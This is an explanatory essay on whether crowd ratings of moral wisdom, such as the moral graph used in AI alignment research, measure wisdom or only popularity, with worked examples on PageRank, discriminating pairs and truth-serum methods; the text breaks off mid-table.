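# How to Check Crowd Ratings of Moral Wisdom When There Is No Answer Key

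## What is a crowd rating of wisdom, and why might it measure only popularity?

A crowd rating of moral wisdom records how many people in a group of ordinary raters judge one value to be wiser than another. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want them to, have begun to collect these ratings to guide chatbots. A chatbot that advises people on abortion or child-rearing has to favour some values over others, and the public has little reason to accept the choices of a small team at one company. An ordinary vote on values would include the public, but it would show only what most people already believe. By asking raters which value is wiser, researchers hope to get a better answer from the same people.

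Nobody has an answer key for moral wisdom. We can check an election forecast against the vote count, but we have no such check on whether a parent does better to encourage curiosity in a child rather than discipline. If 80% of raters call curiosity wiser, they may have recognised a better value or only a common one, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

### From an interview to an arrow

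One detailed way to collect these ratings is moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman describe in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They tried it on 500 Americans recruited online to match the country by age, sex and political affiliation.

Each participant starts by picking one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then interviews the participant about what an AI system should consider in its reply.

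Most people start with a rule, a goal or a slogan, so the chatbot asks follow-up questions. It may ask about a similar choice the participant has made, the good that a rule is meant to protect, an episode from their own life, or someone they admire. The aim is to learn what the person paid attention to when choosing. One participant began by calling abortion murder, and later described a time when they thought they were pregnant, how frightened they had been, and how they now turned to the Bible for guidance.

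GPT-4 uses the conversation to write a *values card* with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of what this person attends to when choosing by the value. The list matters most, because three people who prize honesty can have different cards if one watches for the limits of the evidence, another for ways the listener might misunderstand, and another for whether the words feel true to say. Klingefjord and colleagues count a criterion as a value only if it connects the choice to something the person cherishes. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open and that it allows an intimate talk, but only the intimacy counts as a value. Participants can edit the card until it satisfies them. The participant who had called abortion murder accepted a card titled "Religious Adherence", though only for conversations with fellow Christians.

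When a new card closely matches an existing one, the software offers the participant the existing card instead. This merging makes it possible to count how many people share a value.

For the rating step, GPT-4 looks for pairs of cards in which one could plausibly be a wiser version of the other. For each pair, it works out what both values are really about, what the move to the new value clarifies, and how each item on the old card's list changes. It then turns the result into a short first-person story. In the story that leads from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", the narrator used to force themselves through routines and felt worn out, until a chat with a friend about astronomy had them reading for hours without forcing themselves. The participant sees the story, the two cards and a context, here "when motivation is an issue", and answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether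 the person in the story became wiser.

If a majority agrees that the person in a story became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the person's old value to the new one. The values and arrows make up the *moral graph*, which in this trial had 85 values and 100 arrows. Each participant judged three stories, which the software chose for their closeness to the participant's own card. Five hundred people can therefore supply at most 1,500 judgments, or about fifteen per arrow. *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the same trial by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the organisation behind the method, describes a stricter rule than a bare majority. The team dropped an arrow if a substantial minority pointed the other way, or if the answers scattered widely across the options.

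### What "wiser" means in the method

Klingefjord and colleagues define wisdom as a relation between two values for one person in one context. The person considers value A wiser than value B if, once they learn to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B. A may have brought out what mattered about B all along, an idea the researchers take from the philosopher Charles Taylor, or it may balance B against something else important, an idea they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, gives an example of balancing in which respect for the person one is talking to can explain when honesty should come first and when tact should.

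Many changes of mind fall outside the definition. A parent who moves from discipline to curiosity may feel that they have found a better way to serve the same good, a child's sense of achievement. But a parent who moves from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment has started to care about something else, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a shift in focus. Their definition depends only on whether the step was a gain for that person, not on an ultimate principle such as a duty to maximise happiness.

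Raters, however, answer the looser question of whether a fictional character became wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute treats a yes as a proxy for the belief that the new value is more comprehensive than the old one. The team prompts GPT-4 to make each transition look like a plausible gain, so the stories favour a yes. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that raters may not mean by "wiser" what the definition means, and that nobody has yet measured how far a convincing story can sway people.

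The definition concerns someone who has lived by both values, but the rating comes from someone who may have lived by neither. Such a rater may well fall back on common opinion, which the method's own theory rules out. Edelman and colleagues want any good model of values to separate changes a person would endorse on reflection from drift under outside pressure, and common opinion is an outside pressure.

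### Prevalence, wisdom rating and position in the graph

A moral graph study yields three numbers that are easy to confuse. *Prevalence* is the share of people who hold a value. The *wisdom rating* is the share of raters who judge a transition between two values to be a gain in wisdom, so it applies only to pairs of values. A value's *position in the graph* depends on all the arrows in the graph.

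An invented example shows the difference between how many people hold a value and how many raters think moving to it makes someone wiser. Suppose a friend faces a hard decision, and 100 people each hold one of three values about how to help. Thirty hold Clear Advice (tell the friend plainly what you would do), sixty hold Full Options (lay out every choice fairly), and ten hold Own Words (help the friend work out what the question really is for them). Fifty raters read a story that leads from Clear Advice to Full Options, and 40 of them (80%) say the character became wiser. The Own Words card was added late, so only 20 raters read the story that leads from Full Options to Own Words, and 14 of them (70%) say the same. Both shares are majorities, so the graph gets an arrow for each story.

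If the researchers count direct votes, Full Options wins by 40 to 14. Klingefjord and colleagues instead use PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A page ranks high if other high-ranking pages link to it, and here a value ranks high if arrows lead to it from other high-ranking values.

The calculation can be pictured as a reader moving around the graph. At each step, the reader follows an outgoing arrow with a probability of 85%, the usual setting, and otherwise jumps to one of the three values at random. If a value has no outgoing arrow, the reader always jumps at random. A value's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run.

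The calculation starts each value at a score of one third and updates all the scores together. In each round, every value receives 0.05 from the random jumps (a third of 15%) and, because Own Words is a dead end, a third of 0.85 times the score of Own Words. Full Options also receives 0.85 times the score of Clear Advice, and Own Words also receives 0.85 times the score of Full Options. After one round, Clear Advice has 0.14 and the other two have 0.43 each. After two rounds, Clear Advice has 0.17, Full Options has 0.29 and Own Words has 0.53. With more rounds, they settle at the scores in the table.

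| Value (invented figures) | Prevalence | Direct votes as the wiser value | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Advice | 30% | 0 | 0.18 |
| Full Options | 60% | 40 | 0.34 |
| Own Words | 10% | 14 | 0.47 |

Own Words ranks first although few people hold it and few voted for it. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the design post that preceded the trial, explains the reasoning with an example. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers. Since Alice has deferred to Betty on this matter, it seems fair to count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this method to filling a unique job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following up the referrals.

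Alice might not agree, since she never compared her value with Carla's. Klingefjord and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research. The design post also predicted a trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy, and proposed an adjustable setting for how far up the chain of arrows to go.

A ranking can also depend on very few people. If four of the fourteen people who said yes to Own Words had said no, only ten of the twenty would have said yes. That is not a majority, so the arrow would disappear and Own Words would fall from first place to a score of 0.26, level with Clear Advice. PageRank adds no evidence about wisdom beyond the individual ratings, and any effect of popularity on those ratings carries over into its scores.

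### Discriminating pairs

Popularity alone could produce high and low ratings, even if raters had no insight into wisdom. Suppose each rater says yes when a story ends at the value they hold, says no when it starts there, and tosses a coin when they hold neither value. Suppose also that 30% of raters hold Clear Advice, 60% hold Full Options and 10% hold Own Words. On average, 65% would say yes to the move from Clear Advice to Full Options, made up of the 60% who hold Full Options and half of the 10% who hold Own Words. Only 25% would say yes to the move from Full Options to Own Words, made up of the 10% who hold Own Words and half of the 30% who hold Clear Advice.

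| Transition (invented figures) | Prevalence, old and new value | Rating if raters side with their own value | Rating in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Advice to Full Options | 30% and 60% | 65% | 80% |
| Full Options to Own Words | 60% and 10% | 25% | 70% |

The arrow from Clear Advice to Full Options appears whether the raters are discerning or just favor their own view. Full Options is both more common and rated wiser, so this pair can't separate the two explanations. Full Options may well be the wiser value, since a value can be common because it is good, but we can't tell from the rating.

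Full Options and Own Words are different. If raters sided with their own value, a value that only 10% of people hold would never get a 70% rating. A *discriminating pair* is two values where one has the higher wisdom rating and the other is more widely held. Only such pairs can be used to distinguish wisdom from popularity.

The method's designers were counting on pairs like this. In a footnote to the design post, the Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that raters will often judge minority values wiser than majority ones. Its example is a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner, whose way of advising patients others would recognise as better than their own once they read it. In their trial, Klingefjord and colleagues report that one value, on advice about abortion, rose under PageRank but fell slightly in the direct vote.

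A discriminating pair shows that raters did not simply side with their own value, but it does not show that they recognised wisdom. The story may have persuaded them. Or Own Words may be popular in a way that prevalence misses, because many people admire a value they do not live by. If we checked only what raters practise, a crowd that rewards fashionable ideals would look discerning. Discriminating pairs identify the cases where evidence can count, but the evidence itself has to come from outside the ratings.

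### Checking a measure without an answer key

In the study of measurement, a *ground truth* is an answer known to be correct independently of the readings being tested. For a thermometer in melting ice, the ground truth is 0 °C. *Reliability* is how closely a measure agrees with itself when someone repeats it or changes the judges. *Validity* is how well it measures what people say it measures. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is perfectly reliable, but its readings are wrong.

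A school test is closer to the case of wisdom. An arithmetic test has an answer key for each sum, but the school wants to know whether the pupil is good at arithmetic, and no key exists for that. A test full of long word problems may really measure reading. To check, the school compares the marks with a *criterion*, which is a measure from outside the test, such as the judgment of a teacher who knows the pupils or their results in next year's course. A criterion can be informative even if it is faulty, as when a teacher has favourites. The test's *predictive validity* is how well its marks predict a later criterion.

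Crowd ratings of wisdom have no fixed reference point like the melting ice used to check a thermometer. High reliability would be weak evidence that they measure wisdom, because common opinion is fairly stable, and ratings that measured only common opinion could agree with each other very well. Testing their validity requires an outside criterion. Four kinds of evidence could serve: the judgments of experts and practitioners, agreement across cultures, the direction in which later raters' judgments move, and how well people fare when they live by the values in question.

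Whichever criterion researchers choose, they have to look separately at the discriminating pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an expert panel judges 100 pairs of values, and that the crowd's rating and prevalence favor the same value in 90 of them. The panel agrees with the crowd's rating on 85 of those 90 and on 3 of the 10 discriminating pairs, for an overall agreement of 88%. But prevalence matches the panel on 92% of the pairs, because the panel chose the more common value in the other 7 discriminating pairs. A head count would therefore have predicted the experts' judgments better than the wisdom ratings did.

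## What evidence has been offered so far that the ratings track wisdom?

The moral graph trial included one comparison with an outside standard, for a single value. Most of the other results that Klingefjord and colleagues report concern how participants felt about the process and how much they agreed with one another. Such results are easier to get and easy to mistake for evidence that the ratings track wisdom.

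### The abortion test

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped the graph would bring expert values to the top without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts were. To test this, they needed a separate way to identify experts. They chose the abortion question and counted people with relevant personal experience as experts.

The researchers used a language model to find interview transcripts in which the participant explicitly mentioned having or considering an abortion. It identified 60 conversations, covering 20 distinct values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them, or about 13 conversations. The researchers treated it as the expert value and tracked its rank as they added arrows from more participants. It rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a count of direct votes.

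They read the climb as a sign that expertise surfaces as more people take part. In the abstract they go further and say that expert values often rise to the top, but their evidence is one value in one of the three scenarios.

Informed Autonomy might have risen even if the graph doesn't favor expertise. A value can only move up a ranking if another moves down, so some values will climb in any growing graph, whoever voiced them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the abortion part of the graph holds 40 values and that experienced participants voiced 20 of them. If five of the ten values in the top quarter of the final ranking came from experienced participants, the ranking would not favor expertise, yet a chart of any one of those five could look just like the chart for Informed Autonomy. Nine of the ten would be evidence that the ranking favors expertise. Klingefjord and colleagues give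 no ranks for the other values that experienced participants voiced, or for the values that only inexperienced participants voiced.

They also don't report how common Informed Autonomy was in the whole sample. If many participants held it, its popularity could have raised its ranking, and the arrows leading to it would not come from discriminating pairs. That seems quite possible, since respect for informed choice is common in the United States.

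Informed Autonomy did not rise when the researchers counted each answer once, and PageRank uses only those same answers. So even if Informed Autonomy is the wiser value, the test favours one way of combining the ratings over another, and we learn little about whether a single rater's "yes, wiser" can be trusted. The drop in the direct vote isn't strong evidence against the ratings either, because a vote count favours values that appear in many stories, and a card that enters the pool late appears in few.

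The people who set the standard also helped produce the ratings. Because participants judged stories close to their own cards, those who voiced Informed Autonomy probably judged many that featured it. If the 500 participants had split evenly among the three questions, about 167 would have answered the abortion question, and the 60 experienced people would have made up more than a third of that group. Agreement between two measures is informative only if their errors are independent, meaning they do not share a cause. A mistake common among the 60 could affect both the standard and the ratings.

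The standard for expertise is also a measure of prevalence, taken in a smaller group. Experience is a sensible place to look for expertise, since someone who has faced the decision surely knows things about it that others don't. But the 60 conversations with experienced participants produced 20 different values. The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card was probably among the 60, having told the chatbot that they would once have had an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues took the most common of the 20 values as the expert one.

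Klingefjord and colleagues describe the group's members as women, but they did not have the model check anyone's sex. The group might therefore include a man who said that he and his partner had considered an abortion.

### Cards from another question

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether a value voiced for one question would seem wise for another. They showed each participant a mix of cards from the participant's own question and the other two, and asked which ones it would be wise to apply to the participant's own question. When shown a card from their own question, participants picked it 38.2% of the time, compared with 38.3% for a card from another question. The researchers take the match as evidence that the cards generalise, arguing that participants would otherwise have picked only cards from their own question.

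But participants who ignored the question would produce the same match. The software showed six cards at a time, and 38% of six is about 2.3. Someone who ticks the two or three they like from six pleasant-sounding cards will tick at the same rate whatever the cards' source.

The match also fits poorly with the researchers' argument elsewhere in the paper that values depend heavily on context, and that parenting and medicine each have their own special values. If they are right, a card about homework should do at least a little worse when the question is about abortion.

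The way cards were selected also brought the two figures closer together. The software gathered the 12 cards with the highest share of picks so far and the 12 newest, then showed each participant the six closest in meaning to their own card. A card from another question was shown only if it already resembled something the participant cared about.

The average pick rate can't show whether participants were discerning, but the spread of rates across cards could. Suppose, to use invented figures, that participants picked some cards 70% of the time and others 10%, and that separate groups agreed on which were which. They would then be telling good cards from bad ones, even if the original question made no difference. If every card were picked about 38% of the time, they would be choosing more or less at random. The researchers could also add a few cards with no bearing on the question and see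 whether anyone picks them.

### How rarely raters disagreed

The Meaning Alignment Institute reported in 2023 that 71 possible arrows had enough answers to consider, and that it dropped only two of them because raters disagreed about which value was wiser. In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues say that they left out unresolved conflicts about 4% of the time. They also found one small cycle, in which the arrows lead from value to value and back to the start, and ignored its arrows. The 71 candidates reported in 2023 are inconsistent with the 100 arrows reported in 2024. The simpler majority rule in the later paper may account for the difference, but neither document includes an explanation.

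Low disagreement on a subject like abortion is evidence that the answers are reliable rather than noise. But common opinion could also produce that agreement, so it doesn't show that the ratings track wisdom.

The stories may also have produced some of the agreement. Each one presents the move as a gain, so it is odd to answer that the character became less wise. A stricter test would give other raters a story for the same pair that runs the other way. For example, a narrator might try to live by curiosity, drift from one enthusiasm to the next, and find that discipline let them finish something they loved. If most of those raters also said the narrator became wiser, the agreement would come from the storytelling. Neither document reports how raters answered when a pair had equally persuasive stories in both directions.

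The institute also found agreement across party lines. It searched its data and reports many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had backed different values but both judged the same third value wiser than either. Such cases make it unlikely that party loyalty explains the ratings, but the ratings could still reflect what is popular in both parties. A search through 500 people will also turn up some such pairs by luck, so we need to know how many chance alone would produce before the number means much.

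### What 89% of participants agreed to

Much of the trial's survey evidence is about acceptance. 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People whose first message sounded like a political slogan felt as well represented as everyone else.

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 Americans, on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on short statements that other participants submit. The moral graph scored higher on every question they considered relevant. This is a useful comparison of two ways to consult the public, but people who have spent fifteen minutes talking about their own lives to an attentive interviewer may well prefer that to voting on strangers' statements, whatever the quality of the resulting values.

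Klingefjord and colleagues present most of these figures as evidence of legitimacy, which is fair, since a public process needs people to accept it. But acceptance doesn't establish validity, just as people can feel that a horoscope describes them well without its being true. In 2023 the institute also cautioned that participants had judged only the process, since no model trained on the graph existed, and that satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences that some of them disliked.

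A second survey figure, 89%, could be stronger evidence than this, depending on what participants agreed to. It is separate from the 89.1% who felt represented, and it appears in four versions.

| Where the figure appears | What 89% of participants agreed to |
|---|---|
| Klingefjord and colleagues, abstract | The final graph was fair, even if others did not vote their value the wisest |
| Klingefjord and colleagues, main text | Their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph |
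| Klingefjord and colleagues, appendix on ideology | They endorsed the winning "wiser" value ahead of their own |
| Edelman and colleagues | Both the process and the output were fair, even if their value did not win |

Participants saw their own value beside two neighbours from the finished graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether they thought their value had ended up in a fair position. A participant can accept a place in the middle of the graph and still prefer their own value, just as the loser of an election can call the result fair without thinking the winner was the better candidate.

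The appendix version would be the strongest evidence in the trial. It would mean that most people who held a lower-ranked value gave it up, at least in a survey, for one that other participants had ranked above it. That would be hard to explain by raters favoring their own values, though deference might explain some of it if participants knew which value others had voted wiser.

The appendix refers readers to the main text for its figure, so participants probably answered the question about a fair position. If so, their answers don't support one of the paper's larger claims. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people endorsed the values that others had placed above theirs, and infer from this that people or weaker AI systems might be able to check the moral reasoning of a stronger AI system.

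### The sample and the stories

Klingefjord and colleagues list several limits. They sampled only Americans because of cost, and they don't know how well the process would work in countries as different as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. They also warn that the best value for a human adviser may not be the best one for a chatbot, for instance in therapy. The graph can contain only wisdom that people already have, so it may do badly in situations where nobody has yet become wise.

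Their reliance on GPT-4 for the stories matters most for validity. They acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could shape the result, and they suggest replacing its stories with participants' real accounts of how their values changed. Those accounts would also come from people who have lived by both values, as their definition of wisdom assumes.

Other research gives reason to take the problem seriously. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the experimenters showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice moved people's judgments whether or not it came with an argument. The effect may not be the same size for stories about discipline and curiosity, which don't give a verdict on a dilemma. But the result suggests that raters could still follow the model's lead even if researchers removed every weak argument from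 the stories.

The interview may also influence participants. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect named in its title. If the chatbot shifts what participants care about, their cards partly reflect its influence, and so does any later comparison between cards.

### Work since the trial

In 2023 the institute planned to build a second graph with 100 questions and participants from around the world, train a version of ChatGPT on it, and test whether people found the model wise. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were already training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. No such graph, and no result from it, seems to have appeared.

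In *Wise AI*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within about six months. A language model was to write the training data, and crowd workers were to evaluate the trained model. The work took a different direction, and his final report gives no results and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model trained on synthetic conversations. The institute used a chain of prompts, not a crowd of raters, to work out what deserved attention in each situation. It does not mention a moral graph in its description of the model, and it notes that no paper accompanies the model. The institute asked 78 crowd workers to evaluate the model's answers, and they found them more interesting and novel. Even a much larger study of this kind would not show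 whether the 2023 ratings track wisdom, because the model did not learn from them.

The group also built a software test suite, likewise called *Wise AI*, that automatically picks the wiser of two replies to a moral situation. The group says its GPT-4 chatbot prototype became significantly wiser when it reasoned step by step about the situation. The suite's verdicts need validation as much as the crowd's do, so they can't show that the crowd's ratings track wisdom.

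*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman and colleagues, uses the trial as its main example and adds no new ratings. It lists as an open question whether the method can work with larger and more diverse populations, and describes the wider family of approaches the method belongs to as "still mostly theoretical". The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character*, from February 2026, is a conceptual essay on how OpenAI and Anthropic write down the behaviour they want from their models. No title in the institute's newsletter up to that month mentions a second moral graph, and no other group appears to have published a replication, so the abortion test remains the only check of these ratings against an outside standard.

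The institute published the data from the trial, so others could extend the abortion test without recruiting anyone. If the data link each answer to an interview, they could remove the answers of the 60 experienced participants, rebuild the graph and see whether Informed Autonomy still rises among people who never mentioned facing the choice. They could also shuffle the order in which participants enter the graph a thousand times and count how often Informed Autonomy rises.

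## Can the answers be checked against each other, with no outside standard?

Outside standards are hard to find, and the abortion test shows how easily one can go wrong. Some researchers instead try to work out the best answer from the responses alone, either by asking the crowd for a little more than its answers or by looking at who agrees with whom. On questions of fact, these methods can find the correct answer when most of the crowd is wrong. People who want to separate wisdom from popularity would like to do the same for values.

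### Commoner than people expect

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for their own answer and a forecast of how many others will give the same one. They then choose the answer that is more common than the group forecast. This answer, which they call "surprisingly popular", may be one that only a minority gave.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they remember it as a large, famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also tend to know that the mistake is common, so they expect to be outnumbered, while those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. The average forecast for yes is therefore too high. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, the average forecast for yes is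 too low. Prelec's (2019) conference slides, *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, give the figures for both questions.

| Question | Said yes | Average forecast of yes | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | 67% | 77% | No (correct) |
| Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? | 64% | 59% | Yes (correct) |

Prelec and colleagues explain the result by treating each person's answer as the toss of a biased coin. In their example, 90% of people would say yes in a world where Philadelphia is the capital. Only 60% say yes in the real world, where it isn't and some people have heard about Harrisburg. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so every forecast of the yes share falls between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, so the forecasts overshoot it.

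Suppose people think at first that both worlds are equally likely, and treat their own answer as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability from evidence, someone who says "yes" puts the chance of the first world at 60% (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.6) and forecasts that 78% will say "yes". Someone who says "no" puts the chance at 20% and forecasts 66%. Since 60 people in a hundred say "yes" and 40 say "no", the average forecast is 73%. The actual "yes" share, 60%, is 13 points below that, so "no" wins.

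Counting votes would fail here, because yes has a majority in both worlds. Weighting votes by confidence can fail too. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions, one whose correct answer is no and one whose correct answer is yes. On both, two thirds of people say yes, and the yes voters are 67% sure and the no voters 83% sure. No formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. But the forecasts differ, averaging 81% yes for one question and 42% for the other.

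They prove that the rule finds the best answer under some strong assumptions. The crowd must be very large, and everyone must start from the same background knowledge, reason by Bayes' rule, and know how opinion would divide in each possible world. Each answer must also be more common in the world where it is correct than in the world where it isn't. The rule can still work if people depart from these assumptions a little. If some of them find forecasting too hard and put 50%, the result moves closer to a majority vote, but the correction is still in the right direction. However, the rule can't supply knowledge that the crowd lacks, and if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best will be wrong.

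### Results on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of twentieth-century artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. The online workers who answered the general knowledge questions mostly predicted that answers would split almost evenly, so the rule could correct few of the majority's errors.

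The art-pricing results most closely match the problem with wisdom ratings. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each of them knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when about 25% of the panel chose one. Wisdom ratings could likewise count common opinion once per rater.

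*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar gains. In the study, 720 online workers compared countries by population, films by box-office takings and paintings by price. Combining their votes with even rough forecasts of how others would vote gave better results than using the votes alone.

Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, ask for something simpler, a single guess at what someone else might answer. In one of their problems, people had to work out how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around a circle three times as wide. In their sample, 134 people said three and 16 gave the correct answer, four. People who work out that the answer is four can usually see why others would say three, but those who say three rarely think of four. The method uses this difference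 to rank the answers, and it put four at the top.

This resembles the moral graph's definition of wisdom, since someone who has lived by both values should be able to predict what people who hold the old one will say. But someone who has joined a sect can do the same, because they remember what outsiders believe, even though outsiders no longer understand them. Their new view may be no better than the common one they left.

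### A moral question

The examples so far all have checkable answers. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule on artistic merit and on legal or historical disputes. *Surprising Popularity*, a 2017 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests the morality of abortion as a topic, since the person running the survey never has to learn the truth. The closest thing to an application is in Prelec's slides, where he uses a survey of about 2,000 philosophers on 30 disputed theses to compute odds on the truth from their votes and forecasts. The odds are 2.56 for objectivists over subjectivists and 1.29 for non-physicalists over physicalists. No published study seems to have put moral questions to a crowd, applied the rule, and compared the result with an outside standard.

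In an invented example, a hundred raters read a story in which someone stops trying to cheer up a grieving friend and learns to sit with the friend's grief. Forty raters say that the character became wiser, and on average they forecast that 45% of raters will say so. The other sixty say that the character did not become wiser, and on average they forecast that 20% will answer "wiser". The mean forecast across all raters is 30% (0.4 × 45 plus 0.6 × 20). The actual share is higher, at 40%, so "wiser" is the surprisingly popular answer even though most raters rejected it.

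If the forty have lost someone themselves, this looks like a success, because they know something the rest don't, like the people who have heard of Harrisburg.

Now suppose the story is about someone who used to treat newcomers like any other neighbour and has come to think the town should look after its own first. Forty raters approve but would never say so at work. They hear the view from like-minded friends and forecast 45%. The other sixty almost never hear it and forecast 20%. The mean forecast is again 30%, and "wiser" wins again.

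Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with identical votes and confidence but different correct answers, showing that votes and confidence are not enough to identify the correct answer. The two stories show that votes and forecasts are not enough either. Unless both changes are gains in wisdom, the rule is wrong about one of them, and nobody could tell which from the responses.

Their proof still holds, but the second story breaks one of its assumptions, because the sixty don't know how opinion divides. They forecast 20% because people keep quiet about the view. People would do that whether the view was wise or foolish, so the gap between the vote and the forecast measures how well the view is hidden.

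The rule can also go wrong in the other direction, rejecting a good value because its popularity is well known. Suppose 80% of raters say someone became wiser by learning to admit their mistakes, but the average forecast is 90% because everybody knows how widely people admire this. "Not wiser" then wins, because 20% of raters chose it and the forecast was only 10%.

Prelec states in his slides that the scores identify the people closest to the truth if the spread of opinions contains enough information to establish a single objectively true answer. It plausibly does when the question is about a capital city, but this is in doubt for a moral question.

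Some moral questions may depend largely on facts that the rule can bring out. If all the raters agree that the better way to treat a grieving friend is the one the friend is later grateful for, then the bereaved raters know a relevant fact, and the rule could bring it out. But the survey would not have tested the moral standard, which the raters had agreed on beforehand.

### Paying people for honest answers

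The rule grew out of the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that Prelec published in 2004. He wanted to reward honesty on questions where researchers can't check the answer, such as how many sexual partners someone has had. People again give an answer and a forecast. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's actual share and its average forecast. The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the forecasts together instead of adding them. People also earn points for accurate forecasts.

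In the invented case, the geometric mean forecast for "wiser" is 27.7%, so the raters who chose it score ln(40/27.7), or 0.37. The forecast for "not wiser" is 68.9%, and the raters who chose that score ln(60/68.9), or −0.14.

People treat their own view as a sample of one when they guess what others think. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) cites an experiment that asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who agreed guessed that 61% of other students would agree too, while those who refused guessed 30%. Someone with a given view therefore expects it to be more common than other people think, so reporting it truthfully offers the best chance of a high score. This is as true for a rater who is sincerely mistaken as for one who is right. The people who approve of the town looking after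 its own first would score the same 0.37 as the bereaved.

The scoring method has done well where researchers could check honesty. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. People lost many points for claiming to recognise invented items, and they answered more honestly when their pay depended on the scores.

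Results on opinions are worse. *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) is a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the study's plan before the data came in. The researchers asked 877 people how much they agreed with ten statements that the researchers expected people to be reluctant to endorse, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." Two groups read that an algorithm would measure their truthfulness and that the top half would earn a bonus. One of these groups received part of its bonus midway, to build trust. A third group was offered no bonus. All three groups made forecasts.

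Neville and Williams predicted that the bonus would draw out more agreement with the unpopular statements. Instead, the two bonus groups averaged 23.1 and 22.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, lower than the 25.0 average of the group without a bonus.

They offer two explanations. People who expected scrutiny may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Or the bonus may have worked, and the researchers may have misjudged which answers were honest. For example, people in a fairly young sample may agree without thinking that younger people are more productive at work, because it is a common view, but might disagree if they answered more carefully. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it had no independent record of what people believed. Unlike a claim to recognize an invented brand, an opinion about equality can't be checked against a known answer.

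Participants in such studies usually don't see the formula, so the experiments mostly test what happens when people believe an algorithm can detect lies. Prelec calls this "the 'intimidation' method" in one of his slides.

Neville and Williams count their study as the second registered report to challenge the truth serum. In the first, Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022) failed to reproduce an earlier result on philosophical thought experiments. The original experiment put seven published cases to 402 people. Promising a bonus for honesty changed the pattern of answers on some cases, including those about knowledge and determinism, but made no significant difference on those about torture, virtue and moral responsibility. Of all this work, the original experiment comes closest to moral judgment, and it offered no way to tell which answers were correct.

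### An answer key built from agreement

Anthropologists have a related problem when they question people about a culture without knowing the correct answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed cultural consensus theory for this purpose in 1986. As McCoy and Prelec describe the standard version, each person either knows the answer to a true-or-false question or guesses, and a person's *competence* is the probability that they know. The theory estimates each person's competence and the answer key together, using only the pattern of agreement among people's answers.

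Suppose three people answer the same long list of questions. Any two of them will match whenever both know the answer. Otherwise at least one is guessing, and if guesses are like coin tosses, they will match half the time. So if a person's competence is the share of answers they know, the product of two people's competences equals twice the share of questions on which they match, minus one.

| Pair (invented figures) | Matching answers | Product of competences |
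|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 86% | 0.72 |
| Ann and Cal | 59% | 0.18 |
| Ben and Cal | 58% | 0.16 |

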